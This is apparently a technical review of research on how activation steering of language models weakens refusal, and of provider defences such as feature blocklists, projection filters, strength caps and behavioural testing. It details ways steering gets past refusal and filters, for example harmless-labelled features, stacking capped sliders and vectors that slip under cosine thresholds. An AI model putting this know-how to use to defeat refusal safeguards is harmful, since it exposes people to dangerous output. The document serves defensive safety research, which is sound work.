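Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, measured how often steering breaks refusal when it isn't intended to. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories of harm. Without steering, none of their models gave a harmful answer to any of these requests. They drew 1,000 random directions for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, they also took 1,000 features from Goodfire's SAE. All vectors for a given model had the same length, a substantial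 fraction of the average activation norm. They tested each vector on all 100 requests.

A second language model judged the answers and was told to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. People checked 100 answers it had marked as harmful, one for each request, and agreed that 94 were harmful. False alarms therefore inflate the results only slightly. The check doesn't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

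Llama's average harmful compliance rate was 4.6% whether it was steered with random directions or SAE features. Qwen2.5-7B's rate with random directions was 3.8%. The rates varied widely by subject. Random steering made Llama answer 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% of those about sexual content and economic harm. Llama's MMLU score fell by less than 1%, so a provider that tested only general ability would not notice the problem.

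The two figures of 4.6% are not a fair comparison because the features were applied at a later layer than the random directions, and random steering had much less effect at late layers than at early or middle ones. In a smaller test with both kinds of vector at the same layer and strength, features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often. This is weak evidence that features are more dangerous than random directions, because the test used only one request. The effect of depth may be more useful to a provider, which could allow steering only at late layers if the steering its users want still works there.

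Of the 1,000 features, 817 made Llama answer at least one harmful request. The number that made it answer at least five is 353 in the paper's text but 668 in a figure caption. The lower number is more plausible, since 387 of the random directions made Llama answer at least five, and the random directions had the same average rate as the features.

Some features were clearly more dangerous than others. If each feature had an equal and independent 4.6% chance of breaking each request, the share that broke none would be

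(1 − 0.046)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9%

or about 9 features in 1,000. The actual number was 183. At the other extreme, the most harmful feature broke 35 requests. A provider therefore gains something by finding the worst features, but it can't find them by their labels. According to Goodfire's labels, the most harmful ones represented subjects such as grammar, lists of options and branding.

Features that weakened refusal also transferred poorly between requests. Korznikov and colleagues took the features that made a model comply with at least one harmful request in one category and calculated how often those features did the same for a random request in another. The rate was often close to the second category's average, so a feature that works on one harmful request may not work on another. They also obtained harmful answers through Goodfire's hosted service by steering a feature with a harmless label. In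 most of the models they tested, combining random vectors that had each worked on one request weakened refusal of many others.

Goodfire had already removed what it called toxic features from the SAE it released for this model, so the experiment unintentionally tested a real blocklist. Most of the remaining features could still break at least one refusal.

### How a direction can weaken refusal without opposing it

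Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. The seven features they list individually each broke between 25 and 35 requests, and their cosines ranged from −0.022 to 0.024. Random vectors often have cosines this far from zero. The average for all 30 is slightly higher than chance would explain, but showing whether this is related to harm would require the same average for harmless features.

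The random directions lead to the same conclusion. Almost none of them would exceed a threshold of 0.10, yet 387 in 1,000 broke the model's refusal on at least five requests.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering interferes with the computation that produces a refusal, a nonlinear process that spans several layers. This could happen as in the earlier toy example, where later layers turn a perpendicular push into a push against refusal. Another possibility is that a long enough vector in any direction can make the refusal component relatively smaller, because most current models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it.

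In the toy model, h = (2, −1, 3) has a length of 3.74, and its component along r is 3. After rescaling to length 1, that component is 3/3.74 = 0.80. Now suppose a user adds v = (1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to r, with a coefficient of 4. The activation becomes (6, −1, 3), with a length of 6.78, and the rescaled component is

3 / 6.78 = 0.44

The vector does not change the third number, but the refusal signal that reaches the next layer is little more than half as strong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect would be roughly the same for all random directions and requests, and the experiment found large differences between them.

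### Vectors for compliance and for JSON

People usually steer with vectors made for a purpose, and *Steering Externalities* tests two that a developer might reasonably want. One makes a model more willing to help, and the other makes it write in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Here the developer chooses the vector, and the people who send harmful requests can't see or change it, so the risk exists even when the person steering means no harm.

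The compliance vector came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a helpful reply and the opening of a refusal. The researchers found the main direction separating the two and pointed it towards the helpful replies. The result is in effect a refusal vector with its sign reversed, made without harmful prompts. The JSON vector was the average difference between activations for requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, so it had no obvious connection with refusal.

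Both vectors worked as intended in all three models tested (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B). The share of answers in valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma, but refusals could not fall much in Llama 3 because it refused only 2% without the vector.

The loss of safety in Llama 3 was far larger. On 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set, the compliance vector raised the model's harmful compliance rate from 2% to 38.5%. A later comparison in the same paper gives 4% and 36%. More surprisingly, the JSON vector raised the rate in Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%.

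Both vectors also made prompt attacks more effective. One automated attack, which rewrites a harmful request until the model answers it, succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama 2. Its success rate rose to 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. The JSON vector raised the success rates of two other attacks by 4 and 6 percentage points, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the differences amount to two or three answers.

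The evidence on the JSON vector is less consistent than the headline figures suggest. On a second set of harmful prompts, the researchers counted refusals with two automatic classifiers. The JSON vector reduced refusals by 2 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, according to one classifier, and by 3 to 5 according to the other. Their results also differed for the unsteered models. Llama 3's refusal rate was 25% with one classifier and 86% with the other. The safer conclusion is that the compliance vector weakened refusal, since both classifiers showed this in every model.

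*Steering Externalities* proposes that steering weakens refusal at the start of the answer. A model tends to continue as it began, so an answer that opens with an apology usually ends in refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" or an opening JSON bracket usually complies. The researchers compared the probabilities the steered and unsteered models gave each successive token. The difference was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly leveled off.

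They also propose that steering makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. Suppose the model judges harmfulness by a score w·h, where w is the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Steering changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

If w·v is negative and α is large enough, steering moves a harmful request to the harmless side. The vector v could still pass a filter on r, as with the harmfulness directions that Zhao and colleagues found.

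The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. In a two-dimensional picture of Llama 3's activations, the compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful prompts across the boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. According to the paper, such pictures are only illustrative. On the same model, the JSON vector reduced refusals by at most 3 points, while the compliance vector reduced them by 14 or 56, depending on the classifier. Movement across the boundary is therefore a poor predictor of how many requests a model will answer.

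### Compliance or incoherence

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger effect from a random feature. The team trained SAEs for Qwen3 chat models and looked for a feature that would make the models refuse more, using a random feature for comparison. The table gives refusal rates for the four test conditions with complete figures.

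| Model and test set | Harmful prompts, no steering | Harmful prompts, random feature | Harmless prompts, no steering | Harmless prompts, random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 26.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 41.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 68.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 76.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 4.3% |

Refusals of harmful prompts clearly collapsed. He et al. say that refusals of harmless prompts collapsed too, but the models hardly ever refused those to begin with, and in two of the four conditions they refused them more often.

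The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained at least one of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so nonsense counted as a non-refusal, and so did a refusal worded differently. They didn't check whether the answers were harmful or even coherent, so a missing refusal doesn't necessarily mean a harmful answer. They conclude that the random feature disrupted the models indiscriminately. The refusal feature also produced almost no refusals when they turned it up too far.

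Incoherence is therefore the more likely explanation for much of the drop, though some answers to harmless prompts still contained refusal phrases, which suggests that not all the text had broken down. The comparison also seems to rest on one random feature per model. Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent answers as safe and found harmful answers in only about one case in twenty. Counting refusal phrases overstates how much harmful text a model produces, while counting only coherent harmful answers understates how often steering has stopped it from refusing properly. A provider needs both numbers, since customers will not be happy with a model that avoids harmful answers by writing nonsense.

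### When overlap predicts harm

The near-zero cosines in *The Rogue Scalpel* seem to contradict the regression by Li and colleagues, in which overlap with r explained most of the variation in harm between steering vectors. Both results are possible because the studies differ in several ways.

| Vectors | Overlap with r | Harmful requests | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vectors for nine behaviours | Varies widely, in both directions | Plain, and with two jailbreak templates | Harmful answers, compared between positive and negative steering |
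| Random directions and SAE features | Close to zero | Plain | Coherent harmful answers |
| Compliance and JSON vectors | Not reported | Plain, and with automated attacks | Harmful answers |
| A random SAE feature in each of two models | Not reported | Plain | Missing refusal phrases |

The most important difference is probably the range of overlap. Li and colleagues' vectors fell into two groups, some clearly aligned with refusal and others clearly opposed to it, so overlap varied enough to explain differences in harmful compliance. Random directions and the harmful features that Korznikov and colleagues checked all have overlaps close to zero, so overlap can't explain much of the difference among them, even if a large overlap would be harmful. On the line that Li and colleagues fitted for Llama 2 7B, a cosine of 0.024 against refusal adds less than one percentage point of harmful compliance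 per unit of coefficient. The two studies scale their coefficients differently, but an effect that small is unlikely to explain why one feature broke refusal on 35 requests in 100.

Li and colleagues' measure of harm, the difference between positive and negative steering, also hides one kind of damage. Suppose the rate at coefficient α is roughly

H(α) = H₀ + aα + bα²

where a is the part of the effect that reverses when the user reverses the vector, and b is the part that weakens refusal in both directions. Subtracting H(−α) from H(α) leaves 2aα, and b disappears. Overlap with r also changes sign when the vector does, so it is well suited to predicting a, but the regression contains no information about b.

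In the models that Li and colleagues tested, reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, so a was evidently large. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the near-zero cosines, seems to behave differently. Li and Kasneci found that steering it in either direction could weaken refusal. Subtracting one average rise from the other would leave only 6 points, even though steering did serious damage in both directions.

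Steering strength may explain some of the remaining difference. Li and colleagues used each vector at its natural length, multiplied by at most 1.5, while Korznikov and colleagues scaled every vector to a fixed share of the activation norm. Longer vectors can disturb refusal more without pointing against it. Neither study varied length and overlap separately, so it is unclear how much length matters.

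Prompt attacks are a less convincing explanation. They do make the effects of steering larger. Li and colleagues' vectors typically changed harmful compliance by less than 15 points on plain requests, but often by more than 30 with a jailbreak template. However, overlap was also a good predictor on plain requests, the only kind Korznikov and colleagues used.

The conflict also can't come entirely from comparing averages with single cases. That explanation would fit the poor transfer between requests, since overlap could predict a vector's average effect without predicting which requests it will break. But the harmful features with near-zero cosines each broke at least a quarter of all the requests, so overlap failed to predict even their average effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes conflicting findings about how far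 the harm from steering spreads to the limited range of conditions in each study.

A large overlap with r is probably a strong warning that a direction will weaken refusal, but a small overlap probably doesn't show that it is safe. No study has yet measured a wide range of overlaps for contrastive vectors, features and random directions in the same model, at the same length and with the same judge, so nobody can tell how much of the total danger is due to overlap.

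### What a blocklist or filter would catch

A blocklist based on labels would miss the most harmful features in Korznikov and colleagues' sample, because their labels refer to harmless-sounding topics such as grammar and branding. A provider could instead block features by their measured effect, but it would have to decide how much harm to tolerate. Blocking every feature that broke refusal on at least one request would remove 82% of the sample, and blocking those that broke it on five or more would remove 35%. Blocking only the worst few would have little effect on ordinary users, but an adaptive user who can try many of the remaining features may still find one that works for a particular request.

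Choosing the worst features would also take a lot of computing, as would labelling a whole dictionary by effect. Harmful features transfer poorly, so the provider would need to test each feature on a broad set of requests.

A projection filter would probably catch the compliance vector, but it's less clear whether it would catch the JSON vector. If the JSON vector resembles the formatting vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested, a threshold of 0.10 would accept it. That threshold would also accept all seven harmful features whose cosines are listed. Cleaning wouldn't help either, because subtracting an overlap of 0.024 leaves more than 99.9% of a vector's length.

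Blocking more refusal directions would catch few additional random vectors. With 20 blocked dimensions and a threshold of 0.10, a filter rejects about 4 random vectors in 1,000, whereas 387 broke at least five requests. A provider could lower the threshold to catch more of these harmful vectors, but the filter would then reject harmless vectors at about the same rate unless the harmful ones overlapped more with the blocked directions.

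A wider filter might work better on SAE features, which aren't random. Korznikov and colleagues compared their features with only one refusal direction, so some features could point against another direction in a concept cone, or against the direction the model uses to recognise harm. Goodfire's SAE and the Llama model are public, so a provider could test this by measuring each feature's overlap with a larger set of refusal directions and checking whether the harmful features differ from the rest. The measurement would take very little computing, but apparently nobody has published the result.

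## Capping how strongly users may steer

Unlike a blocklist or a projection filter, a cap on steering strength doesn't require the provider to recognise dangerous directions. It limits how far a user can push the activations in any direction, including the random ones that sometimes stopped the model from refusing and any that nobody has identified yet. But it also limits legitimate steering in the same way.

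Part of the reason strength matters is the rescaling described earlier, which can shrink the refusal signal even when a vector doesn't oppose it. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation. If it is c times as long as the activation, the sum is √(1 + c²) times as long, and rescaling leaves the refusal component at

1 / √(1 + c²)

of its former size. That is 45% at c = 2, 80% at 0.75 and 97% at 0.25. For small pushes, halving the strength therefore removes almost three-quarters of this particular loss. Steering also disturbs refusal in other ways, which may not follow the same curve.

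### What a provider can cap

| Cap | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per feature | How far each slider moves | A strong push from several sliders together |
| Total norm | The length of the combined vector | A short vector in a very effective direction |
| Number of features | How many sliders a user moves at once | A strong push from a few well-chosen features |
| Push along r | Movement against the known refusal direction | A push in any other direction |

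A cap per feature is the simplest to build into a slider but the easiest to get around. Suppose each feature may contribute a vector of length M at most, and a user sets ten perpendicular features to that limit. By Pythagoras, the total length is

√(10 × M²) = √10 × M ≈ 3.2M

If each slider is capped at M, a quarter of the average activation norm, its effect looks modest. But ten sliders at the cap, each steering an orthogonal feature, together push by about 3.2M, or 0.79 of the norm. Features that overlap add up faster. Ten features with a cosine of 0.1 between each pair give about 4.4M, and ten near-duplicates give almost 10M.

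A cap on the total norm closes this gap. The provider adds the user's changes into one vector u. If u is longer than the limit L, the provider multiplies it by L/|u|. With L at half the average norm, each of the ten sliders in the example would contribute 0.16 of the average norm instead of 0.25. The direction stays the same, so the user gets the same mixture at a lower strength. The cap also works on uploaded vectors. If users can steer at several layers, it has to cover the running total, as a projection filter must.

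Limiting how many features a user may steer stops them from combining many small pushes. But a limit of one or two would make legitimate suppression unreliable, because suppression often requires turning down several echo features together.

A provider that already has a projection filter doesn't need a separate cap on the push along r. A vector that passes a threshold of τ and a norm cap of L can push against refusal by at most τ × L. With a threshold of 0.10 and a cap of half the norm, the maximum push is 5% of the norm. Without the filter, a user could steer along −r all the way up to the norm cap. Subtracting r once at full length moves the average harmful activation exactly onto the average harmless one, so a norm cap larger than the length of r allows that entire shift. The provider can measure r to check whether its cap is that large.

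Typical activation norms differ between layers and models, so the provider should set the cap as a multiple of the average norm at the steered layer. It should exclude special tokens from that average, or their large activations will make the cap too high for ordinary tokens.

### Limits based on a feature's own range

Goodfire's 2024 preview limited users to steering each feature between minus and plus the largest value it reached in the texts used to label it. This limit takes almost no compute to calculate and suits each feature's scale.

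The rule is more permissive than it looks, though, because a feature may reach its maximum at only a few tokens in a text, while a user can hold it there for the whole answer with a slider. The range also includes negative values, which this SAE never gives a feature and which someone would use to turn refusal down.

Goodfire's pirate demonstration with Llama 3.3 70B shows what happens as one feature's strength rises.

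| Strength | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech | Not described |
| About 0.5 | Full pirate speech | Starting to slip |
| 0.6 | Full pirate speech | Mostly right, except the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Full pirate speech | Many wrong, some converted to nautical units |
| 1.4 | Full pirate speech | All wrong |

A cap of 0.6 would have kept the pirate voice and most of the facts, while a cap of 0.4 would have removed nearly all of the intended effect. The useful range was narrow, at least for this feature and question. Goodfire doesn't define its unit of strength, so 1.0 isn't necessarily the feature's maximum under the earlier rule, and other features may need quite different limits.

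### Harm at strengths that leave general ability intact

Tests of random vectors and SAE features by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering can make a model unsafe before it makes it incompetent, so a cap set where test scores start to fall would be too high. Before the tests on all 100 requests described earlier, they tried eight strengths, from 0.25 to 2.0 times the average activation norm, on a single harmful request. The table gives the results they report in figures.

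| Model | Vectors | Harmful requests | Strength | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features | One | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features | One | 0.75 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | One | 2.0 | 18% |
| Falcon3-7B | Random | One | 0.75 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random or SAE features | 100 | 0.75 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 100 | 0.5 | 3.8% |

The strengths in the last two rows are the highest at which Korznikov and colleagues considered general ability largely intact. Llama lost less than 1% on MMLU at 0.75, so a provider that set its cap by MMLU would allow steering with SAE features that broke 4.6% of refusals across all 100 requests. The results for a single request probably understate the danger at lower strengths, since SAE features broke the refusal of that request only 1% of the time at 0.75.

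Falcon's highest rate was 3%. Above a strength of 0.75, its answers increasingly became nonsense, which the judge counted as safe. Cao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, where weak steering produced few harmful answers and very strong steering produced badly degraded text. A provider therefore has to test every strength up to its cap. If it tests only the cap, the model could look safer than it does at half that strength because its answers no longer make sense.

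A service's default strength isn't necessarily safe either. Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers from Goodfire's hosted model by steering with a harmless-sounding feature at the service's default settings. Their few examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happened. Any reasonable cap would allow the default strength, so the provider would also have had to lower the default to prevent these answers.

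### How much strength ordinary steering needs

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how strongly a model can be steered before its abilities suffer. He tested vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down gave 56 cases. For each case, he looked for the steering strength that had the largest intended effect while keeping the performance loss on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a fixed limit. He then checked both the effect and the loss on new questions.

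| Largest loss allowed | Cases where some steering was possible | Cases that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

A cap that kept every test score from falling by more than one point would rule out more than half of this steering, partly because Raj allowed for statistical uncertainty by rejecting any strength whose loss might plausibly exceed the limit. Raising the limit to three points allowed nearly all the cases, and raising it to five added little.

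Even at strengths that met the three-point limit, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average on a set of mathematics problems that Raj hadn't used to choose the strengths, though with only 64 problems most of the individual drops could be chance. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and this decline correlated closely with the steering strength relative to the activation norm. More worryingly for a provider, steering against refusal at these strengths still reduced it in open-ended answers, from 2.62 to 2.25 on a four-point scale, so preserving test scores doesn't guarantee that refusal stays intact.

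AutoSteer, Goodfire's automatic steering tool, seems to have steered much harder than Raj's limits would allow. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) gave it 14 requests, mostly for everyday styles such as humorous, concise or empathetic, and compared it with putting the same requests in the prompt. On 171 MMLU questions, the 8B model scored 46% with AutoSteer and 66% with prompting, and the 70B model scored 73% and 87%. When steered toward educational, accessible answers, the 8B model got 25% right, about the same as guessing among four options. They tested only the strengths AutoSteer chose, so a weaker setting might have worked acceptably. A cap that protected answer quality would still have weakened one of Goodfire's main tools.

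Other recent measurements differ on whether weak steering can leave performance almost unchanged. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), weak steering made a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning much shorter with little loss of accuracy on mathematics problems, but stronger steering sharply reduced accuracy. The strength was set by limiting how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities, and it was close to the point where accuracy began to drop. A provider could set a cap for each vector in the same way. By contrast, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's performance fell rapidly and steadily on all four tasks it covers as ordinary steering grew stronger. The papers scale strength differently, so their numbers don't give a common cap.

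*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Increasing a method's strength generally increased both its intended effect and its side effects. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall. Users prevented by a cap from steering strongly can therefore often get a similar result, with fewer side effects, by asking for it in the prompt, but researchers who study the activations themselves can't use prompting as a substitute.

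### Where to set the limit

Few honest users want steering so strong that the model starts getting facts wrong or writing nonsense, so a provider loses little by forbidding it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cap would be around 0.75 of the activation norm. This would prevent the worst results with random vectors, including the 18% rate at a strength of 2.0, but leave the average rate of 4.6%.

A lower cap restricts honest users more. A cap of 0.5 would have cut the harmful compliance rate for SAE features on the single request from 1% to 0.2%. That would greatly reduce accidents, but an adaptive user who tried 1,000 features on that request could still expect about two to work. Jailbreak prompts make steering more dangerous at the same strength, so a provider that wanted to account for them would need to lower the cap further.

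A fairly low cap on vector length may still allow legitimate steering if the vectors are well made. In Raj's tests, the contrastive vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on it. A well-made vector, whether legitimate or harmful, gets its effect mainly from its direction, so it can be short. In seven of the eight pairs that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested, the tampered vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the untampered one, so a cap on length would not distinguish them.

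A single cap for every feature is therefore a poor choice. The provider can gradually increase the strength of each popular feature or vector, set its cap where the intended effect levels off, and also cap the total norm to control combinations. It can then measure harmful answers at the same strengths and compare the two curves. Apparently no published study has measured both for the same vectors over a range of strengths, so no cap has been shown to be both safe and useful. The results for Llama suggest that the useful and harmful ranges overlap. If so, a cap can make harmful answers less common but can't prevent them without also blocking some of the steering that honest users want.

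## Testing a vector by its effect on refusals

A provider can also measure a vector's effect, regardless of its direction, by running the model with and without the vector on harmful and harmless requests and comparing the answers. This can detect a vector that weakens refusal through a direction nobody has identified. It also lets the provider approve a vector that makes the model answer more harmless requests without answering more harmful ones, which a projection filter would reject if the vector overlapped with r.

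For a provider that makes vectors from users' prompts, screening the prompts instead of testing the vectors works badly. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag texts that looked harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts and none of the 448 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 texts in sets that the researchers had tampered with to weaken refusal.

### Running the test

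1. The provider collects harmful requests on many subjects, some plain and some inside jailbreak prompts. It adds harmless requests, including a good number that merely look dangerous.
2. It records the unsteered model's answers.
3. It steers with the vector at several strengths up to the cap, and in both directions if users can reverse the vector, and records the answers again.
4. A second language model sorts the answers into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and incoherent text. People check a sample.
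5. The provider rejects the vector if harmful compliance rises by more than a set limit.

The test needs to include jailbreak prompts. The three vectors that Li and Kasneci tested in Qwen 7B raised harmful compliance by only 0.6 percentage points on plain requests, but by 24 points with one jailbreak template. On 300 plain requests, a 0.6-point increase is about two extra harmful answers, which a provider could easily attribute to chance. *Steering Externalities* recommends including automated attacks and repeating the whole test whenever the vector, the steered layers or the strength changes.

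Li and Kasneci compared six strengths under seven conditions (plain requests and six types of jailbreak). With 100 requests per condition at each strength, a test like theirs requires 4,200 answers per vector.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose a vector breaks a share p of the model's refusals, and the provider draws n test requests at random from the kind it worries about. The chance that the vector passes without a single failure is

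(1 − p)ⁿ

A vector that breaks a fraction p of refusals passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the vector passes 100 tests 37% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so if a vector passes all n tests, the provider can be 95% confident that it breaks less than about 3/n of refusals.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that a vector breaking 1% of refusals passes |
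|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

The tests have to be independent, so ten answers to each of 30 requests don't count as 300 tests. The limit applies only to the mixture of requests as a whole. If the provider spreads 300 requests over ten subjects, each subject gets 30, and the highest plausible rate for any one of them is about 10%. This matters because steering can affect subjects very unevenly. For example, random vectors made Llama answer far more requests about fraud than about sexual content.

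Mistakes by the judge change the numbers too. If it misses a fifth of harmful answers, the limit after 300 clean tests rises from 1% to 1.25%. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 200, about 78% of perfectly safe vectors will fail at least one of 300 tests. People should check every flagged answer before the provider rejects a vector.

Requiring zero failures makes sense only if the unsteered model refuses every test request. Otherwise the provider has to compare the two sets of answers. Let b be the number of requests that the model refuses without steering but answers harmfully with it, and c the number that change the other way. Then

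rise in harmful compliance = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

With 400 requests, b = 20 and c = 8, the rise is 3 points and the standard error is 1.3 points, so the true rise probably lies between 0.4 and 5.6 points. A provider that tolerates a rise of 2 points can't confidently approve or reject this vector without more tests.

### Learning what to subtract

A provider may be able to repair a vector that fails. The learned correction from Li and Kasneci, which did much better than orthogonalisation in the earlier comparison, uses a behavioural test to decide what to subtract. It applies the orthogonalisation formula with a learned direction q, of length 1, in place of r:

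v* = v − (v · q) q

It then stretches v* to the original length of v. Only q changes during training.

To train q by small adjustments, Li and Kasneci needed a measure of refusal that varies smoothly, which a judge's verdict doesn't. They used the probabilities of words that often appear in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Let P(t) be the unsteered model's probability for such a word t, and S(t) the steered model's. The safety loss is

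the sum over refusal words of P(t) × log[P(t) / S(t)]

averaged over many harmful prompts and the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answer. If steering cuts the probability of "sorry" from 0.8 to 0.4, that word adds 0.8 × log 2, or about 0.55, to the loss. If steering raises it to 0.9, the word contributes about −0.09. Training can therefore make the steered model refuse more readily than the unsteered one.

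The two limits described earlier, on the intended effect and on false refusals, keep this from going too far. Training treats both as constraints on next-token probabilities. With v* these must stay close to those with v over 16 tokens, and refusal words must not become more likely on harmless prompts that look dangerous. The training combines the three measurements as

safety loss + λ₁ × (change in effect − tolerance) + λ₂ × (increase in false refusals)

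It alternates between adjusting q to reduce this total and adjusting the two weights. Each weight rises while the model violates the corresponding constraint and falls, to a minimum of zero, while the model satisfies it by a margin. This avoids having to choose the weights by hand for every vector, but it doesn't guarantee the best q or exact compliance with the constraints.

The table shows each model's highest harmful compliance rate across the three behaviours and seven conditions. Averages can hide the most effective attack, which an attacker would choose.

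| Model | No steering | Original vector | After subtracting r | After subtracting q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 43.5% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 20.6% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 8.3% |

Subtracting r hardly changed the worst case in Qwen 7B or Llama, but subtracting q brought it close to or below the unsteered level in every model.

The correction also worked against attacks that Li and Kasneci had left out of training. On three automated attacks, the original vectors raised harmful compliance by an average of 9 points in Qwen 7B, 21 in Qwen 14B and 12 in Llama. With the corrected vectors, the changes were −9, +2 and +1 points.

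The correction showed some weaknesses under stronger steering. Li and Kasneci trained q at coefficients of 0.5 or less and tested it at up to 1.5. They report that the remaining rise in harmful compliance never exceeded 5 points, but that is true only of averages over the three behaviours. In Llama at the highest strength, the corrected vector for corrigibility still raised harmful compliance by up to 12.5 points, compared with 47 for the original vector under the same template. A provider should train and test a correction at the strongest setting it allows.

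Giving up more of the intended effect added little safety. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen 14B, the tightest tolerance kept 93% of the effect and brought harmful compliance 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. The loosest tolerance kept only 40% of the effect and brought harmful compliance 4 points below that rate.

### Removing harm or adding refusal

The machine-learning conference ICML lists this paper as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. The results are good evidence that the safety cost is reducible. It is less certain that the cost is separable, meaning that the vector contains a harmful part that one can simply remove.

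Orthogonalisation always leaves a vector perpendicular to r, so the provider knows what it has removed. A learned q can do much more. Take a toy vector v = (1, 0, 0), with the refusal direction along the third axis. Orthogonalisation leaves v alone because it is already perpendicular to r. But if training arrives at q = (0.71, 0, −0.71), subtracting it gives

v* = (1, 0, 0) − 0.71 × (0.71, 0, −0.71) ≈ (0.5, 0, 0.5)

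which points halfway towards refusal. In fact, with the right q and the stretching, the method can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees away from it. Only the two constraints keep it close to the original.

The corrected vectors may therefore be safer partly because they contain a new push towards refusal. That would help explain why harmful compliance in the Qwen models fell below the unsteered rate, since removing the damage alone should only return it to that rate. Li and Kasneci don't report the overlap between q and r, or between v* and r, which would help show whether this explanation is right. A provider may not care why the vectors are safer, as long as they still work and the model doesn't refuse more harmless requests.

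They also tried removing two, four or eight dimensions from the power-seeking vector in Qwen 7B, but none of these balanced safety and effect better than removing one. This is weak evidence about how many directions refusal has, because the method always subtracts a single vector from the steering vector, so one well-chosen q can always achieve the same result as a larger subspace. The differences must come from how well the training went.

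The directions learned for the three behaviours had pairwise cosines of 0.24 to 0.84. They overlap enough that their average can help with a new vector, as it did with sycophancy, but a provider that wants the full benefit has to train a new q for each vector. Training took 90 minutes per vector for the two smaller models, and at that rate a thousand uploads a day would occupy about 63 graphics processors full time. Qwen 14B took about two hours per vector on a newer processor.

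*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proposes a score that a provider could use to audit a vector. The score measures how much of the vector lies along "sharp" directions, where small changes to the steering vector change the model's output most. In a Qwen model, ordinary contrastive steering cut refusals from 78% to 36%, and steering without the sharp component raised them to 98%. Since 98% is well above the unsteered rate, a provider would need to check that the model still answers harmless requests. The score could help the provider decide which vectors to test most thoroughly.

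### Building refusal into the vector

A provider that makes vectors for its users can include refusals in the data from the start. *Steering Externalities* tries this with STEER-BIND, a safer version of the harmful compliance vector from its main experiment. The researchers paired 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful prompts with refusals, then extracted the main direction from the mixture. They tested the resulting vector on Llama 3 8B.

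| Steering | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance, plain requests | Harmful compliance, automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| STEER-BIND | 1% | 5% | 76% |

STEER-BIND avoided 97% of the added harm on plain requests and 85% under the automated attack. But the experiment can't show whether the new vector is still useful. A vector that did nothing would produce the first row, and STEER-BIND's results are within three points of that row in every column. With 100 harmless requests, the difference between refusing 2% and 1% is a single answer. Gemma 7B would have been a much better test because it refused 18% of harmless requests without steering.

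Mixed data may also not solve the problem in general, because a fixed vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount and in the same direction for every request. It can make the model more likely to answer harmless requests and to refuse harmful ones only if later layers respond to that shift differently for the two kinds of request.

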